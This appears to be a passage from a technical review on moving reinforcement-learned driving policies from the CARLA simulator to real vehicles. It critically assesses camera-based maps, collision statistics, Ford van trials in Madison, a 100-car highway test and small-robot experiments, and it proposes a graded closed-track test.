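Huang and colleagues compared the resulting maps with exact ones on 200 frames from CARLA. They measured overlap as the area that both maps assign to a class, divided by the area that at least one map assigns to it. The overlap was 0.35 for roads, mainly because the camera-based maps marked 51% of the area as road when only 31% was. It was below 0.01 for vehicles, pedestrians, lane markings and traffic lights. The camera-based maps showed roughly where the road was, but almost never put a vehicle or pedestrian in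 exactly the right cells.

On real recordings, the area marked as road changed little between successive frames, with an average overlap of 0.94. Huang and colleagues consider this stability important for smooth control, but it does not show that the road was marked correctly.

### Training in two phases

Huang and colleagues first tried to train the policy with camera-based maps and a new set of actions at the same time, but training was unstable. They therefore divided it into two phases:

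1. For about a million steps, the policy received exact maps from CARLA and learned to choose a path curvature and a speed, which simple controllers can carry out on any vehicle.
2. For another 500,000 steps, it received maps that the camera software had created from CARLA's images.

This is a form of noise injection with realistic errors, because the software that produced the errors in training also ran on the van. MILER's policy was not trained with such errors.

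To describe what can still go wrong, they derive a lower limit on the return on the real road:

real return ≥ simulated return − C₁ε_seg − C₂ε_pid − C₃δ/(1 − γ)²

Here ε_seg is the segmentation error, ε_pid is the controllers' error in following the chosen path, and δ is the total variation distance between the observations in the second training phase and those on the real road. The constants depend partly on how sensitive the policy and the reward are to small changes. Developers can reduce the errors separately, with better segmentation, better controllers or more realistic training images.

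Like Zhang and colleagues' bound on the harm an opponent can do, the formula gives a very loose guarantee because it divides by (1 − γ)². C₃ is twice the largest possible reward, so with a discount factor of 0.98 and rewards between 0 and 1, the last term alone equals the largest possible return when δ is only 0.01. Maps from a simulated town and from real streets in Wisconsin are very unlikely to be that similar.

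### Fewer collisions with worse inputs

In simulation, Huang and colleagues used their method on three policies trained with different rewards. The ChatScene-SAC policy collided in far fewer drives after it switched to the inaccurate camera-based maps, which seems paradoxical. The table compares the original policies, which used exact maps and ordinary steering commands, with the versions at the end of the second phase.

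| Policy | Share of drives with a collision | Average distance per drive | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-SAC | 85% → 33% | 320 m → 72 m | 11.3 → 25.7 |
| VLM-RL | 46% → 40% | 237 m → 101 m | 8.9 → 17.6 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 27% → 30% | 236 m → 86 m | 9.7 → 22.4 |

This is mainly because the drives became much shorter. At its original risk per metre, ChatScene-SAC would have collided in about 19% of 72 m drives, but it collided in 33%. Collisions per kilometre rose for all three policies. They also rise when calculated as the share of drives with a collision divided by the average distance. This gives lower figures than the last column, perhaps because that column averages over individual drives.

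Huang and colleagues attribute ChatScene-SAC's lower collision rate to shorter and more cautious driving. Its average speed did fall from 17.1 to 14.7 km/h, but this was small compared with the drop in distance driven. The other two policies drove faster with the worse maps, and VLM-RL's speed rose from 11.0 to 18.2 km/h.

In separate tests on ten routes, DriveVLM-RL's success rate fell from 57% with the original set-up to 27% with the full method. Of the 30 drives with the full method, 8 succeeded, 9 ended in a collision and 13 ended because the policy ran a red light. Without adaptation, the original policy succeeded in 20% of drives with camera-based maps. The full method's gain over that is about two successful drives out of 30, which could easily be due to chance. The adapted policy also averaged more collisions per route, 0.3 compared with 0.2. These results do not establish that training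 on the inaccurate maps made the policy safer.

### The Ford van trials

Huang and colleagues then tested DriveVLM-RL and VLM-RL on a full-size electric Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin. The van had three lidars, seven cameras and a radar, but the policy's map came only from the front camera. The route came from a previously recorded satellite-positioning track. All trials took place on one day in December 2025, at no more than 15 km/h. The table shows the number of successful trials.

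| Task | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a car that changes speed | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Drive around a stationary obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Respond to a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian nearby | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

A trial failed if the safety driver had to prevent a collision or traffic violation, or if the van did not finish in time. At the stop sign, the driver intervened in 4 of DriveVLM-RL's 20 trials and 16 of VLM-RL's. In one failure, VLM-RL slowed behind a parked car but did not steer around it. In another, it kept driving towards a pedestrian at the crosswalk.

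Both policies were trained with rewards based partly on a vision-language model, a network that relates images to text. VLM-RL's reward compared each scene with fixed descriptions of a clear road and a collision. DriveVLM-RL's also used a second model that described specific dangers, such as a pedestrian crossing. Neither model ran in the van's control loop. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference in safety to DriveVLM-RL's richer reward. This is plausible, but they tested only one adapted network for each reward, so part of the difference may be due to chance in training.

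The trials show that a policy trained in CARLA can control a real van using a very rough map, but not that it does so safely. There were 4 interventions in 20 trials, so the true intervention rate at the stop sign could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Huang and colleagues call the trials a proof of concept.

A separate safety layer may also have contributed to the successful trials. It limited the van's speed and how quickly it could steer. In the published pseudocode, it also brakes fully if an obstacle comes within a set distance. If that check was active, it may have prevented some collisions that the policy would have caused. The layer did not prevent every dangerous approach, since VLM-RL still required many interventions.

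Before these trials, Huang and colleagues ran the DriveVLM-RL policy on recorded camera images while the van stood still. In the scene with a stop sign and a pedestrian, the policy chose an average speed of 32.4 km/h in frames without a detected danger and 30.0 km/h in frames with one. The lower speed confirms that the policy reacted to the danger, but both speeds are far above the van's limit of 15 km/h, so the replay cannot explain how the van stopped in the real trials.

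The van also drove on simple road layouts with little traffic. In simulation, DriveVLM-RL was trained in one CARLA town. Both the adapted policy and the original one, which received exact maps, succeeded in at most 10% of drives in four other towns. A more accurate camera map would therefore not be enough to make this policy drive well in a new town.

### A hundred cars on a highway

The largest road test of reinforcement-learned control covered a much narrower task. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium put 100 cars with automated speed control into morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which each driver brakes slightly harder than the one ahead. Human drivers steered and supervised the cars.

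The learned controllers received only a few numbers, such as the car's speed and information about the vehicle ahead and traffic further along the road. In most of the cars, they adjusted the settings of the factory-fitted adaptive cruise control, which still kept the distance to the vehicle ahead.

This made the transfer from simulation much easier, because a car measures its own speed accurately and the simulator did not have to reproduce textures, shadows or the shape of a pedestrian. If the learned controller chose a poor target speed, the cruise control could still brake. The test therefore shows that reinforcement learning can work in ordinary traffic when its inputs are simple and other software handles immediate danger, but not that a policy can steer through a city using camera images.

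Commercial use can be even harder to interpret. Talpaert and colleagues name Mobileye's path planning as an example of deep reinforcement learning in commercial vehicles, but its use there does not show how it responds to sensor faults. To show that, an operator would have to publish failure rates under specific disturbances and separate the learned policy's contribution from that of the surrounding safety software.

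### Small robots

Small vehicles allow riskier experiments because a collision does little harm. Amano and Azumi (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility*, trained a policy for an electric wheelchair with DreamerV3, using images of only 64 × 64 pixels. During training they varied the brightness, contrast and colours of the images and added Gaussian noise. In a corridor, the real wheelchair steered around a cardboard box in every trial, with the box placed at two distances. Amano and Azumi did not test a policy trained without the image variations, so it is unclear how much they helped.

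In *Experimental investigation of pose informed reinforcement learning for skid-steered visual navigation*, Salvi and Krovi (2025) trained a four-wheeled robot to drive between rows of cones. After about 5 million steps, the reward in simulation had levelled off, but on the real robot the policies failed in sharp bends or kept stopping and starting. They drove stably only after at least 15 million steps. A policy may therefore not be ready for a real vehicle even when its reward in simulation has stopped rising.

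Neither experiment required very fast perception. The wheelchair drove at up to 0.3 m/s, so it would travel at most 15 cm if its detector missed the box for half a second. A car at 50 km/h would travel 7 m in that time. The wheelchair's corridor also had no traffic, and the box did not move.

### A graded test on a real car

Neither the MILER track test nor the Ford van trials included step-by-step increases in perception errors, a road user deliberately hidden behind an obstacle, or a comparison between policies trained with and without perception errors. The rain during the second MILER vehicle's laps was a real disturbance, but the vehicle, light and weather changed together, so their separate effects are unknown.

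A more controlled test would be fairly easy because both policies receive a map from separate perception software, which researchers could alter on the real car before it reaches the policy. On a closed track with soft obstacles, they could erase an obstacle from the map for 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds, or add a false one. The car would still have its real steering, brakes and delays, and the researchers would know the exact error in the map.

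In MILER, the car needs 21.4 m to stop from 30 km/h and its map extends 30 m ahead, which leaves 8.6 m, or about one second of travel. Such a test might therefore find the limit when an obstacle is missing from the map for the first second after it comes within range, because the car then has no margin left unless it can steer around the obstacle.

Closed-track tests with hidden road users could also use the paired approaches proposed earlier for camera-based policies. A soft dummy would move out from behind a parked van in half of the runs.

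The test would also need many more runs than the van trials. Suppose one policy collides in 20% of runs and a better one in 10%. Detecting this difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 200 runs per policy. At five minutes each, the 400 runs would take about 33 hours of driving, which is practical on a closed track. The two policies would have to take turns in the same vehicle so changes in light and weather affect both equally.
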